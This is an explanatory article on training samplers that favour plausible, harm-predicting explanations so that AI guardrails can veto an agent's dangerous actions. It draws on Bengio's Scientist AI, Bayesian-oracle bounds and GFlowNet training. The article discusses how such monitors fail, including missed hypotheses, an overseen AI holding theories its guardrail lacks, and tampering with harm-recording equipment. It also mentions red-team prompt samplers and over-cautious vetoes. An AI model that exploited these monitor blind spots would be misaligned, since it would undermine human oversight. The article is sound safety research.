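# Harm-tilted target distributions: training hypothesis samplers to favour plausible explanations that predict harm

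## Why a safety guardrail would search for harmful explanations

A harm-tilted target distribution is a probability distribution over explanations of some data, in which an explanation's weight increases with its plausibility and with the harm it predicts from a particular action. The idea is part of research on AI guardrails, programs that check what another AI system proposes to do and block it when the risk looks too high. In the simplest version, the weight is the explanation's probability given the data multiplied by the probability that the action causes harm if the explanation is true. Researchers would train a neural network to draw explanations in proportion to those weights, so that unlikely explanations that predict disaster turn up often enough for the guardrail to act on them.

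This is still closer to a proposal than a tested method. No published experiment appears to have trained a sampler to target plausibility times harm over explanations of data. The available measurements come from samplers that write test prompts for language models. Their target has the same form, but a prompt doesn't explain data, so those results apply to explanations only by analogy.

### Why one good explanation is not enough

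*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system in which one AI proposes an action or an answer and a second AI estimates the probability that it will lead to harm. The system checks every proposal before acting on it and rejects any whose probability of harm crosses a set threshold. Yoshua Bengio wanted this kind of check because, as he explained in *AI Scientists* (2023), current safety testing consists of spot checks, in which testers try a finite number of questions and learn nothing certain about the rest. A human can't review every action of a fast system, so a machine has to do it.

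The machine then needs a probability of harm, and the obvious source is a network that fits the data well. Suppose an industrial plant has years of logs in which a certain valve is open whenever the pressure in a tank is high. The pressure may open the valve, which is there to relieve it, or the open valve may feed gas into the tank and raise the pressure. Both explanations fit the logs. Now suppose an AI agent proposes to open the valve manually. Almost nothing can go wrong if it is a relief valve, but the tank may burst if it is a feed valve.

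More logs of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, give the example of two correlated variables, A and B. Observation alone can't in general show whether A causes B or B causes A, although the two models predict different results when someone intervenes. A network trained in the usual way may adopt either model without anybody noticing. Bengio makes this his central objection to maximum likelihood (choosing the model that makes the data most probable) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards) in his February 2024 post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Both tend to pick one explanation and drop the others, so the resulting system is sometimes confidently wrong.

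The Bayesian remedy is to keep every explanation that survives the data, each with a weight. A hypothesis, or theory, is a candidate explanation of the data that also predicts what an action would lead to. Its prior, P(H), is its weight before anyone looks at the data. Bengio suggests setting the prior by length: if writing the hypothesis down takes L bits, the prior is proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. Its likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability it gives to the data D. The posterior combines the two:

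P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". This is the plain posterior, p. A mode of it is a hypothesis, or a cluster of similar ones, that holds a concentration of probability, and a realistic posterior may have a great many of them, far apart.

Suppose the plant's manual describes a relief valve, and the posterior is 0.999 for that explanation and 0.001 for the feed valve. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.0001 if the valve is a relief valve and 0.9 if it is a feed valve. Weighting these by the posterior gives an overall probability of harm of about 0.001, and nine tenths of that comes from the unlikely feed-valve explanation. Bengio's 2023 rule was to reject an action when this average passes a tiny threshold that humans choose. The rule works if someone can compute the average exactly. A guardrail that estimates it from 100 draws has about a 90% chance of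 never drawing the feed valve, in which case its estimate will be ten times too low.

### Drawing explanations from a trained network

Bengio's hypotheses could be arbitrary computer programs, which nobody can list in full, so in practice a guardrail has to work from samples. The traditional tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from one hypothesis to the next by small random changes and, given long enough, visits each in proportion to its probability. It does badly when the modes, or regions of high probability, are far apart and tiny compared with the search space, because moving between them can take exponentially long, as Jain and colleagues explain. It also has to run a new search for each new question.

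Amortized inference moves the computation into training. Engineers train a neural network once, over many examples, and it then produces samples directly, even for new questions. Besides speed, the hope is that the network will generalize to modes that no search has reached, if the modes already found follow some pattern. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with three modes that line up on a grid and suggest a fourth.

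A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is an amortized sampler for objects built from parts. It starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random with probabilities that the network supplies, until it picks an "exit" step that completes the object. The pieces might be fragments of a molecule, or arrows in a diagram of causes and effects. In the basic version, only the finished object gets a reward, which can be any non-negative number. Training adjusts the network until it produces each object with probability proportional to its reward, so an object with twice the reward should come up twice as often. Reinforcement learning normally trains for the highest reward instead. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, compare the process to a liquid that enters at the empty object and divides at every choice. When training has succeeded,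 the amount that reaches each finished object equals its reward.

If the reward is prior times likelihood, the trained network samples from the posterior. Nobody has to first compute the normalizing constant Z, the sum of the reward over all objects, which is the step that makes exact Bayesian calculation infeasible. Jain and colleagues report a small example, a GFlowNet that builds causal graphs one arrow at a time and whose probabilities for individual arrows came close to the exact ones. The method doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so a harm score can be multiplied in as an extra factor.

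*GFlowNet Foundations* states that if the modes have no structure from which a learner could guess where the next one lies, training the network is as intractable as the search it replaces. Ordinary scientific hypotheses probably share some structure. It is less clear that explanations predicting rare catastrophes do, since they may look nothing like the explanations around them.

### Bengio's 2024 proposal

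The February 2024 post begins with an idealized AI that keeps track of every plausible hypothesis. If the data are genuine, these would include the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive. So if none of them predicts major harm from an action, the correct one doesn't either, and the AI can go ahead. If any of them predicts major harm, the AI shouldn't act.

Bengio turns this into a test. Given an action a in a context c, look for a hypothesis H such that

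P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

The left side is the probability that H is true and harm follows, which equals the posterior probability of H times the probability of harm under H. One such hypothesis is enough for a veto. What counts as harm is also uncertain. Bengio would rather have the AI consider all plausible readings of the word than learn from human-labelled examples, because a network could too easily overfit the labels.

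This differs slightly from the 2023 rule. The average probability of harm is the sum of these joint probabilities over all hypotheses, so one hypothesis above the threshold puts the average above it too. But many hypotheses with small joint probabilities can also push the average above the threshold, even if none exceeds it alone. The verdict therefore depends partly on how finely one divides the hypotheses. But a veto comes with a particular explanation that people can inspect and argue about.

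To find such an H, Bengio proposes sampling from P(H | harm, a, c, D), which is the probability of each hypothesis given that the action has caused harm. This distribution is the joint probability above divided by P(harm | a, c, D), which is the same for every H, so the hypotheses sampled most often are the ones closest to triggering the veto. At the plant, the feed-valve explanation goes from one draw in a thousand to nine in ten.

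Bengio compares this with the worst-case scenarios that sometimes come to mind when a person is about to act. They think of a possibility that fits everything they know and would be a catastrophe, so they hesitate and perhaps take a safer path, even if it is slower or less rewarding. The comparison seems a good one, partly because a frightening thought isn't by itself a reason to stop. Sampling on the assumption of harm will produce an explanation that predicts harm for almost any action, however safe, so the guardrail still has to check each explanation's joint probability against the threshold.

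When harm is nearly impossible, the distribution conditioned on harm becomes unreliable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses the general problem, that conditional probabilities are undefined when the premise has effectively zero probability, and suggests that a guardrail reject such queries. That makes sense for a question about a bizarre scenario, but it would be a strange policy when the premise is the harm, since a tiny probability of harm is good news.

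A search that finds nothing proves little unless the search is very good. Bengio asks for heuristics strong enough that failing to find a dangerous H inspires confidence or, better, a neural network that proves mathematically that none exists. Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple proposed exploring the latter approach. Later that year, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proved bounds on the probability of harm, under assumptions.

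### How the sampler can fail

Everything now rests on the network that draws the hypotheses. Bengio sorts its errors into three kinds: missed modes, spurious modes and inaccurate probabilities.

Inaccurate probabilities are the mildest kind of error. The network has the right hypotheses but gets their probabilities somewhat wrong. More training helps, and engineers can measure the remaining error and widen the safety margin to cover it. A spurious mode is a hypothesis that the network treats as plausible despite the evidence against it. It makes the guardrail too cautious, because the guardrail can block a harmless action based on a false hypothesis, but the network still considers the correct one. Bengio doesn't find this very worrying, though an operator who faces constant false alarms might.

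A missed mode is a hypothesis that has a high posterior probability but to which the network assigns almost no probability. If the missed hypothesis is the one that predicts the action will kill people, the guardrail will confidently approve the action. Bengio therefore singles out missed modes as the serious danger.

A missed mode is also the hardest error to notice. Engineers can catch a spurious mode by drawing hypotheses from the network and comparing them with the data, then use each mismatch to correct the network. They can't correct a missed mode this way unless they first draw it. Suppose the true posterior gives a hypothesis a probability of one in ten and the network gives it one in a billion. A million draws will almost certainly not include it, and all of them may pass the engineers' checks even though the network underestimates that hypothesis's probability by a factor of 100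 million.

So the hypotheses for training must also come from other sources. Bengio suggests a second, more exploratory generator and the theories that humans have already written down. If the AI has learned the scientific literature and rejected whatever the data contradict, any theory it misses is one that humans have missed too.

The post also argues that if the same posterior both proposes and vetoes actions, a theory missing from one role is missing from the other, so the system can't use a theory to plan something harmful while failing to predict the harm. This argument is much weaker when the guardrail monitors a different AI, which may well have the theory that the guardrail lacks.

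### Where the Scientist AI design stood in mid-2026

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a system along these lines called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the design. The core of the design is a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. An amortized sampler called the Explainer proposes latent statements, which are claims about the world that nobody has observed directly but that would help to answer the question. The Predictor estimates how likely those claims are to be true, and the system can average over several sets of them to refine its answer.

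The guardrail is the same Predictor, used to estimate the risk of harm if the system releases an answer and the risk if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would add too much risk, the system withholds it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would cause harm, so the system withholds the 55% figure.

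*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) argues that the part that generates hypotheses needs less trust than the part that estimates probabilities, because the estimator checks whatever the generator proposes. This is persuasive for bad hypotheses, but the estimator can't check a good hypothesis that the generator never proposes, which is the missed-mode problem again. The paper's formal definition of the Explainer requires statements relevant to the query but doesn't mention harm. The paper's safety theorem doesn't solve the problem either. It concerns Predictors whose errors line up to permit a disaster, and LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), excludes one-off honest mistakes from the argument. A sampler's failure to find an explanation that predicts catastrophe could be such a mistake.

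The system was still being built in 2026. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Whoever builds the sampler has to choose its target distribution, which sets how often each explanation should come up. Under the plain posterior, an explanation that predicts catastrophe may appear once in a thousand draws, or once in a billion. Conditioning on harm makes such explanations appear more often, but it also includes every far-fetched disaster that the data haven't quite ruled out.

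## Ways to combine plausibility and harm in one target

An unlikely disaster and a far-fetched one may predict the same harm, so a target distribution can only separate them by how it weighs the harm score h against the plain posterior p. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have worked out several ways to do this, mostly for other purposes, and they behave quite differently on the same hypotheses. An invented example makes the differences easy to compute. Suppose a guardrail is judging one action, and the data leave these hypotheses standing:

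| Hypothesis | p | h | p × h | Share of total p × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 7.0% |
| B | 0.089 | 0.001 | 0.000089 | 6.9% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 15.5% |
| D | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 0.00081 | 62.8% |
| E | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 7.7% |
| F (a million hypotheses) | 10^(−12) each | 1 | 0.000001 in all | 0.08% |

Ordinary sampling turns up explanations like A, B and C. D and E are unlikely but not absurd, and the guardrail needs to find them. F represents the paranoid explanations, each of which has a one-in-a-trillion probability and predicts certain disaster.

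The expected harm of the action is the sum of the p × h column, about 0.00129. D and E together hold a thousandth of the posterior but account for about 70% of the expected harm. A hundred draws from the plain posterior include D or E with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. When the draws include neither, the guardrail's estimate of expected harm will average about 0.0004, less than a third of the correct value.

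### The product as the posterior given harm

The simplest target multiplies the two columns. Bengio wanted to sample hypotheses on the assumption that the action has caused harm, and Bayes' rule turns that assumption into a product:

P(H | harm, a, c, data) = P(H | data) × P(harm | H, a, c) / P(harm | a, c, data) = p(H) × h(H) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p × h over all hypotheses. The derivation assumes that learning which action is being considered doesn't change the probability of H. If a well-informed agent proposes the action, the proposal may be evidence about the world, in which case it belongs in the data.

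Under this target, a hypothesis's share of the draws equals its share of the expected harm. About three draws in five are D, and about one in 1,300 is a member of F. Because h can't exceed 1, a hypothesis's unnormalized weight can't exceed its plausibility. This protects the sampler against any single far-fetched hypothesis, but not against a large number of them. If F contained a billion hypotheses instead of a million, they would make up 44% of the draws.

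The product also discards the scale of h. If every h in the table were a million times smaller, the sampler would produce the same mix of hypotheses, and only Z would show that the action was safer.

### The product as a tool for measuring expected harm

Z is the expected harm, and the product is the best distribution for estimating it. This follows from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. To estimate Z, we can draw hypotheses from any distribution q and take the mean of h(H) × p(H) / q(H). Dividing by q(H) corrects for drawing some hypotheses too often. If q is the product target, p × h / Z, everything cancels except Z, so every draw gives the same answer and one is enough. For example, a draw of D gives 0.00081 / 0.628 and a draw of A gives 0.00009 / 0.070, both of which equal 0.00129. The plain posterior needs about 50,000 draws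 to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value.

Writing down the ideal q is circular because it requires Z. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) therefore uses a neural network to approximate it. The method estimates P(data, harm) with a network trained on the product and P(data) with a network trained on the plain posterior, then divides the first estimate by the second.

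The usual shortcut estimates both quantities from one set of draws instead of using two networks. *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference* (Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues, 2020) shows that, however good the sampler is, the shortcut's mean squared error with N draws is at least about (1/N) × (the average of |h − Z| under p)². In the A to F example, this floor is an error of about 17% with 100 draws. The best single target for the shortcut is p × |h − Z|, which puts half its draws on hypotheses that are less harmful than average.

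Draws from the product alone are a poor basis for the shortcut because they come mostly from hypotheses with little posterior probability, which makes the estimate of P(data) very noisy. When Goliński and colleagues tried this, the results were far worse than with plain posterior draws. A harm-tilted sampler can therefore be good at finding D without helping to estimate how improbable D is.

Goliński and colleagues train the network for the product by simulating pairs of hypotheses and data from the model, then raising the network's log-probability of each hypothesis, given its data, in proportion to the hypothesis's score. This requires neither the posterior nor Z. The method is inefficient when high scores lie where the prior is low, as they would for rare catastrophes. In that case, they recommend drawing the training hypotheses in proportion to prior times score.

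The method was tested on two problems. The first was to compute the chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds a threshold, given a noisy measurement of it. A network trained on the plain posterior typically placed no samples beyond the threshold. In one dimension, the best version of the shortcut needed about a thousand times as many samples as the two-network estimator to reach the same relative error. In five dimensions the advantage shrank, and the two-network estimator no longer beat the theoretical error floor. The second problem involved a cancer treatment, with a simulator of tumor growth, two noisy measurements of the tumor and a loss that depended on its final size. With two draws from each network, the estimator performed as well as plain posterior sampling did with about 10,000 draws.

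The cancer example is probably the closest published work to a harm-tilted hypothesis sampler, since it multiplies a posterior by a loss. But its hypotheses are numerical settings inside one fixed model, where neighboring values behave alike. A guardrail would have to sample rival explanations with different structures, and the result is only weak evidence about whether a network can learn to do that. The method also helps little when harm varies little across the plausible hypotheses. The product is then nearly the same as the posterior, and the shortcut can be more accurate because its errors cancel.

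### An exponential tilt for a posterior that may be wrong

Both uses of the product assume that the posterior p is correct. If p is only roughly right, we can ask how bad the action could look if the true weights were some q that differs somewhat from p. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log(q/p), which is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p.

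Imagine an adversary who picks the weights q to make expected harm as large as possible, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from p. The adversary maximizes

E_q[h] − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q[h] is the average harm score under q. Since h equals β × log exp(h/β), the two terms combine into one:

−β × Σ q(H) log [ q(H) / ( p(H) exp(h(H)/β) ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between q and the distribution proportional to p × exp(h/β). A KL divergence is never negative, so the adversary does best by choosing that distribution.

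Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, derive the same formula slightly differently. They consider every distribution within a KL divergence C of the posterior and prove that the one with the highest expected loss is the posterior times an exponential of the loss. Each C corresponds to one value of β, and a larger C means a smaller β. They also show that KL is the only divergence in its family for which processing the data in batches gives the same worst case as processing them all at once.

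The choice of β matters a great deal:

| Hypothesis | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.8% | 8.7% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| B | 8.9% | 0.9% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| C | 1.0% | 0.1% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| D | 0.2% | 70.7% | 9.0% | ≈ 0 |
| E | 0.03% | 19.3% | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| F | ≈ 0 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 99.5% |

At β = 1 the target barely differs from the posterior. The KL divergence is about 0.0008, so it would take about 1,300 draws to reach odds of even 2.7 to 1 about which of the two distributions they came from. Yet the expected harm doubles, to 0.0026. An error in the posterior too small to notice can therefore double the expected harm, which seems a good reason for a guardrail to account for the worst case among nearby distributions as well as the average.

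At the other extreme, as β approaches zero, F dominates and the target approaches the rule the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, which assumes the worst possible hypothesis, however implausible. Watson and Holmes reject that rule as extremely pessimistic, and a guardrail that followed it would veto nearly everything.

The exponential responds to differences in harm, whereas the product responds to ratios. Hypothesis C is 200 times as harmful as A, so the product boosts it 200-fold relative to A. At β = 0.1, the exponential boosts it by only about 22%. This makes the exponential a poor way to find moderately harmful explanations, though it may suit a guardrail meant to catch only near-certain disasters. Replacing h with log h and setting β to 1 turns the exponential into the product. Other values of β then raise h to the power β, which is a kind of tempering.

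Statisticians mostly apply the exponential to draws they already have. Watson and Holmes reweight each posterior sample by exp(h/β). Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, do the same to check conclusions about brain connectivity and village social networks. Reweighting takes little compute, but it can't add a hypothesis that the sampler never drew. In the example, nine out of ten batches of a hundred draws contain neither D nor E. Watson and Holmes also warn that the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the tilt gets stronger. Training a sampler directly on the tilted target is an attempt to avoid both problems.

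Even a perfectly trained sampler would miss any hypothesis to which p assigns zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that the KL divergence becomes infinite if q gives weight to such a hypothesis. The adversary can therefore increase a hypothesis's probability only if it is already above zero under p.

Prompt samplers already use the exponential form. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee et al., 2024) combines a prompt's toxicity score with its likelihood under a reference language model, using one constant to set the weight of each. Lee and colleagues warn that a much smaller β would likely push the sampler towards unnatural prompts that merely fool the toxicity classifier, their version of F. However, a prompt's likelihood measures how natural the text is, not whether anything it says is true.

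### A plausibility floor

Another option is to stop trading plausibility against harm. The guardrail sets a minimum plausibility ε, gives zero weight to everything below it, and weights everything else by h alone:

target(H) ∝ h(H) if p(H) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

With ε at 10^(−5), F disappears, E gets 52% of the draws, D gets 47% and C gets 1%. E is one-ninth as plausible as D but is now drawn slightly more often, because it is slightly more harmful and its lower plausibility no longer counts against it.

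Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, apply a plausibility threshold to test prompts. Their sampler kept producing gibberish, to which toxicity classifiers randomly give scores of around 0.2 or 0.3. The standard remedy multiplies a power of the prompt's likelihood by a power of its toxicity. They argue that this distorts the target and ties the sampler too closely to the reference model, so that it neglects unusual but effective attacks. Instead, they average the log-probabilities of a prompt's least likely tokens and set the reward to zero if the average falls below a threshold. Otherwise, the prompt keeps its full toxicity reward.

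The same reasoning partly applies to hypotheses. A paranoid explanation's high harm score means little, as with gibberish, and a floor removes the explanation without penalizing D. But the floor creates a problem that hardly arises for prompts, because hypotheses don't come in natural units as prompts do. If someone splits D into a hundred variants that differ in some irrelevant detail, each with p = 0.000009, they all fall below the floor and the most important explanation is lost. If someone splits D into only two variants, both pass with full weight, so D's total weight doubles. The product avoids this problem because the variants' shares add up to the original share.

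The height of the floor is also critical. A floor of 0.0005 excludes E. A floor below 10^(−12) admits all of F, which then accounts for practically every draw. If the guardrail can compute only prior times likelihood, it must estimate P(data) before it can apply an absolute floor. A relative floor doesn't require that estimate, and it is the basis of the strongest theoretical result in this area.

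### What the Bayesian Oracle bounds prove

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, studies how a guardrail could bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. The paper uses the analogy of a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as the right member's. The paper's mathematics also covers members who aren't equally credible.

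All the results assume that the set of theories is countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and that it includes the true theory, which has a prior above zero. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory assigns it a probability.

Proposition 3.3 covers the easy case, in which the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and no two theories are identical as distributions. Take the theory that maximizes p × h. After enough data, the proposition states, its harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. Call the true theory T and the maximizer M. Then

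p(T) × h(M) ≥ p(M) × h(M) ≥ p(T) × h(T)

and dividing by p(T) gives h(M) ≥ h(T).

This supports the product less than it seems to. The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. Once there is enough, the true theory is the most probable one, so a guardrail could use that theory without multiplying by h. The proposition gives no guarantee in the case that is hard for a guardrail, the one in the table, where D may still be the true theory.

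Proposition 4.3 drops the assumption of independent, unchanging data. Its proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior can't rise on average as data arrive. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock rarely multiplies many times over, so the true theory's posterior rarely collapses: with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior. It follows that, with the same probability and at every moment,

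h(T) ≤ max over H of [ p(H) × h(H) ] / ( δ × prior(T) )

This applies to any amount of data, but the denominator is usually tiny. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the operator wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The largest p × h in the table is D's 0.00081, so the bound is 1.62, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To guarantee a true harm probability below 1% under these assumptions, a guardrail using Bengio's 2024 veto would have to reject any action for which some hypothesis has p × h above 0.000005. Hypothesis A's p × h is 18 times that threshold, even though the action is almost perfectly safe under A.

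Proposition 4.5 replaces the product with a credible set. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every moment. The highest h in the set is therefore an upper bound on the true harm probability. In the example, the bound moves in jumps:

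| α | Credible set | Highest h in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | A, B, C | 0.02 |
| 0.0004 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.99 |

With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01, α has to be below 0.0005, so D is included and the bound is 0.9. This bound is high but meaningful, unlike 1.62.

For this reason, the paper favours the most harmful theory in the credible set over the maximizer of the product. The maximizer can also miss danger. Without D in the table, C has the largest p × h, with h = 0.02. A guardrail that rejects actions above 0.1 would then approve the action, even though E, with h = 0.99, is still credible. A credible set with α = 0.00005 contains E, so the guardrail would block the action. However, the paper acknowledges that approximating the credible set is computationally much harder than approximating the posterior, because the guardrail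 must know how each theory ranks against the others.

Nobody knows the true theory's prior either, so an operator has to guess a safe α. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit of description, a true theory 20 bits long has a prior of about one in a million, so α would have to be even smaller. As α shrinks, the set eventually fills up with stories like F.

The credible set can also help prevent tampering with the equipment that monitors harm. Suppose one theory defines harm correctly and another defines it as whatever the equipment records as harm. The two make identical predictions until the equipment fails, so no earlier data can separate them. When α is small enough, the set very probably includes both. If the correct theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

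An online note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that the guarantee depends entirely on the true theory being in the set. Checking that would mean checking that the AI's picture of the world is adequate, which is what the guarantee was meant to provide. The note also claims that there is no fallback if the assumption fails. That is a bit too strong for independent data, where the authors argue that the posterior can settle on whichever theories come closest to the truth. But it may not settle on just one of them. In their example, a coin is fair, one theory says it is biased towards heds and the other says it is equally biased towards tails, and the posterior swings between the two forever. The objection still largely stands, because a theory that comes closest on past data needn't be close on harm.

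### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these rules on a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. Pulling an arm gives a reward equal to the number of its paying features, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if a reward exceeds a certain limit and the machine explodes. The agent favors arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

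Before each pull, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a threshold. The experiment consisted of 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. One used the maximizer of p × h, one used the credible set, one used the ordinary average over the posterior, and one used the true theory, which would not be available in practice.

The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1, even this guardrail often failed, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10% risk of explosion give a 93% chance of at least one. The posterior average had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

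With α near 1, the credible set rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so the agent was safe but earned very little. In between, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both explosions and reward. The maximizer of p × h was about as restrictive as the credible set with a low α, though the game breaks Proposition 3.3's assumptions, because the data depend on the agent's earlier choices and two hidden lists can predict the same rewards.

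The guardrail seems to become less useful here as the guarantee gets stronger. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and at low values of α the guardrail blocks nearly everything. In a separate run of 10,000 episodes with randomly chosen arms and no guardrail, larger values of α overestimated the harm more often than the theorem requires. But they usually underestimated it for arms with a true explosion probability of one half, so the overestimates were mostly for arms that needed the safety margin less.

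The guardrails could also compute all 1,024 posterior probabilities exactly, so the experiment compares decision rules and doesn't test any sampler. When no hypothesis can be missed, the plain average does about as well as the cautious rules. The bandit experiment doesn't test the argument for a harm-tilted target, which is that a real guardrail can't list its hypotheses and may never draw D.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio puts over-caution first among the open problems. He suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help, but he gives no bound on how much harmless activity the guardrail would prevent.

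### Probability of harm or amount of harm

So far h has been the probability of a yes-or-no event. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it treats a broken wrist and a thousand deaths alike if both count as harm. One fix is to count only the worst outcomes as harm, as Bengio did in 2024 by speaking of major harm, such as people dying. The guardrail then ignores lesser injuries or needs a separate check for them.

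Alternatively, h can measure severity. Watson and Holmes use a numerical loss throughout, and the product works with one too. But severity has no natural ceiling, and the ceiling on h was what kept F's share small. Suppose the disaster in E is a thousand times as bad as the one in D, and the disasters in F are a million times as bad. F's share of the product rises from 0.08% to about 91%, so the sampler mostly produces explanations with odds of a trillion to one against. The exponential would be far worse, because it puts severity in the exponent. Watson and Holmes assume a bounded loss and note that one can always cap it. Here, though, the cap would largely determine which catastrophes the sampler finds, so choosing it is as much an ethical decision as a technical one.

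It is also not obvious how to add up harms. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, show that summing everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. Under that sum, a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people counts the same as certain harm to one person, which many people would object to.

Harm also needs a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures how much worse off a person is than they would have been under some default action. Without that comparison, conditioning on harm favours hypotheses under which disaster happens whatever the AI does, and these are no reason to reject the action. The Scientist AI guardrail of Bengio and colleagues makes the comparison by measuring how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm).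 A rise in probability from 0.0005 to 0.0013 adds about 0.96 to the log-odds, while an equally large rise from 0.4 adds only about 0.003. A sampler built for such a guardrail would presumably need a harm score that measures the increase under each hypothesis and gives zero weight to any hypothesis under which the action makes no difference. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs a separate analysis where doing nothing is itself dangerous.

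## Training a sampler on the harm-tilted target

A network can't learn a harm-tilted target by copying correct answers, because nobody knows the right probability for one hypothesis without first summing over all the others. For a single finished hypothesis, though, a program can often compute the reward, which for the product target is

R(H) = P(H) × P(data | H) × h(H)

Trajectory balance is a way to train a GFlowNet from rewards like this. *Trajectory balance* (2022) proposed it because earlier losses compared the flow into and out of each partly built object, so information about the final reward spread back slowly through long constructions. Trajectory balance compares the whole construction with the final reward at once. This should suit long explanations, since a hypothesis gets its harm score only when it is complete.

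### One training step

If the sampler writes each hypothesis as text, one step goes like this:

1. The network writes a hypothesis H one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of its choices gives q(H), the network's current probability of producing H.
2. A program computes log P(H), log P(data | H) and log h(H), and adds them to get log R(H).
3. The program computes the loss, (log Z + log q(H) − log R(H))², where log Z is a number that training adjusts along with the network.
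4. An optimizer changes the network's weights and log Z slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss.

Hypothesis D from the earlier table has a posterior of 0.0009 and a harm score of 0.9. Suppose its prior is 0.0001, it gives the data a probability of 0.000009, and the overall probability of the data is one in a million. The logarithms of D's prior, the probability it gives the data, and its harm score then add up to −20.93. If log Z is already correct at −20.47, but the network produces D only once in a thousand draws, log q(D) is −6.91 and the loss is (−20.47 − 6.91 + 20.93)², or about 42. The number in the brackets is −6.45, which means the network produces D about 630 times too rarely, so the optimizer raises both q(D) and log Z. If the next draw is A, and the network gives A a probability of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.07, the number in the brackets is positive and the optimizer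 lowers both q(A) and log Z.

If the loss is zero for every possible hypothesis, then q(H) equals R(H)/Z. Since these probabilities add up to 1, Z must equal the total reward, so the network samples exactly from the target. Whitammer and colleagues prove this for GFlowNets in general.

The loss has to be zero on every possible hypothesis, but training measures it only on the hypotheses the network draws. Suppose the network in the example produces A, B and C in the right proportions to one another, but practically never D or E. If the learned Z settles at the total reward of A, B and C, the loss is practically zero on everything the network draws, even though Z is 3.4 times too small. Nothing in the training log shows the error. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) explains that each update also treats the distribution that supplied the hypotheses as fixed, so the optimizer doesn't account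 for what the network will draw next. An undrawn hypothesis becomes more likely only incidentally, when an update lowers the probability of a drawn one such as A and that probability has to go elsewhere. The usual remedy is to train on hypotheses from other sources.

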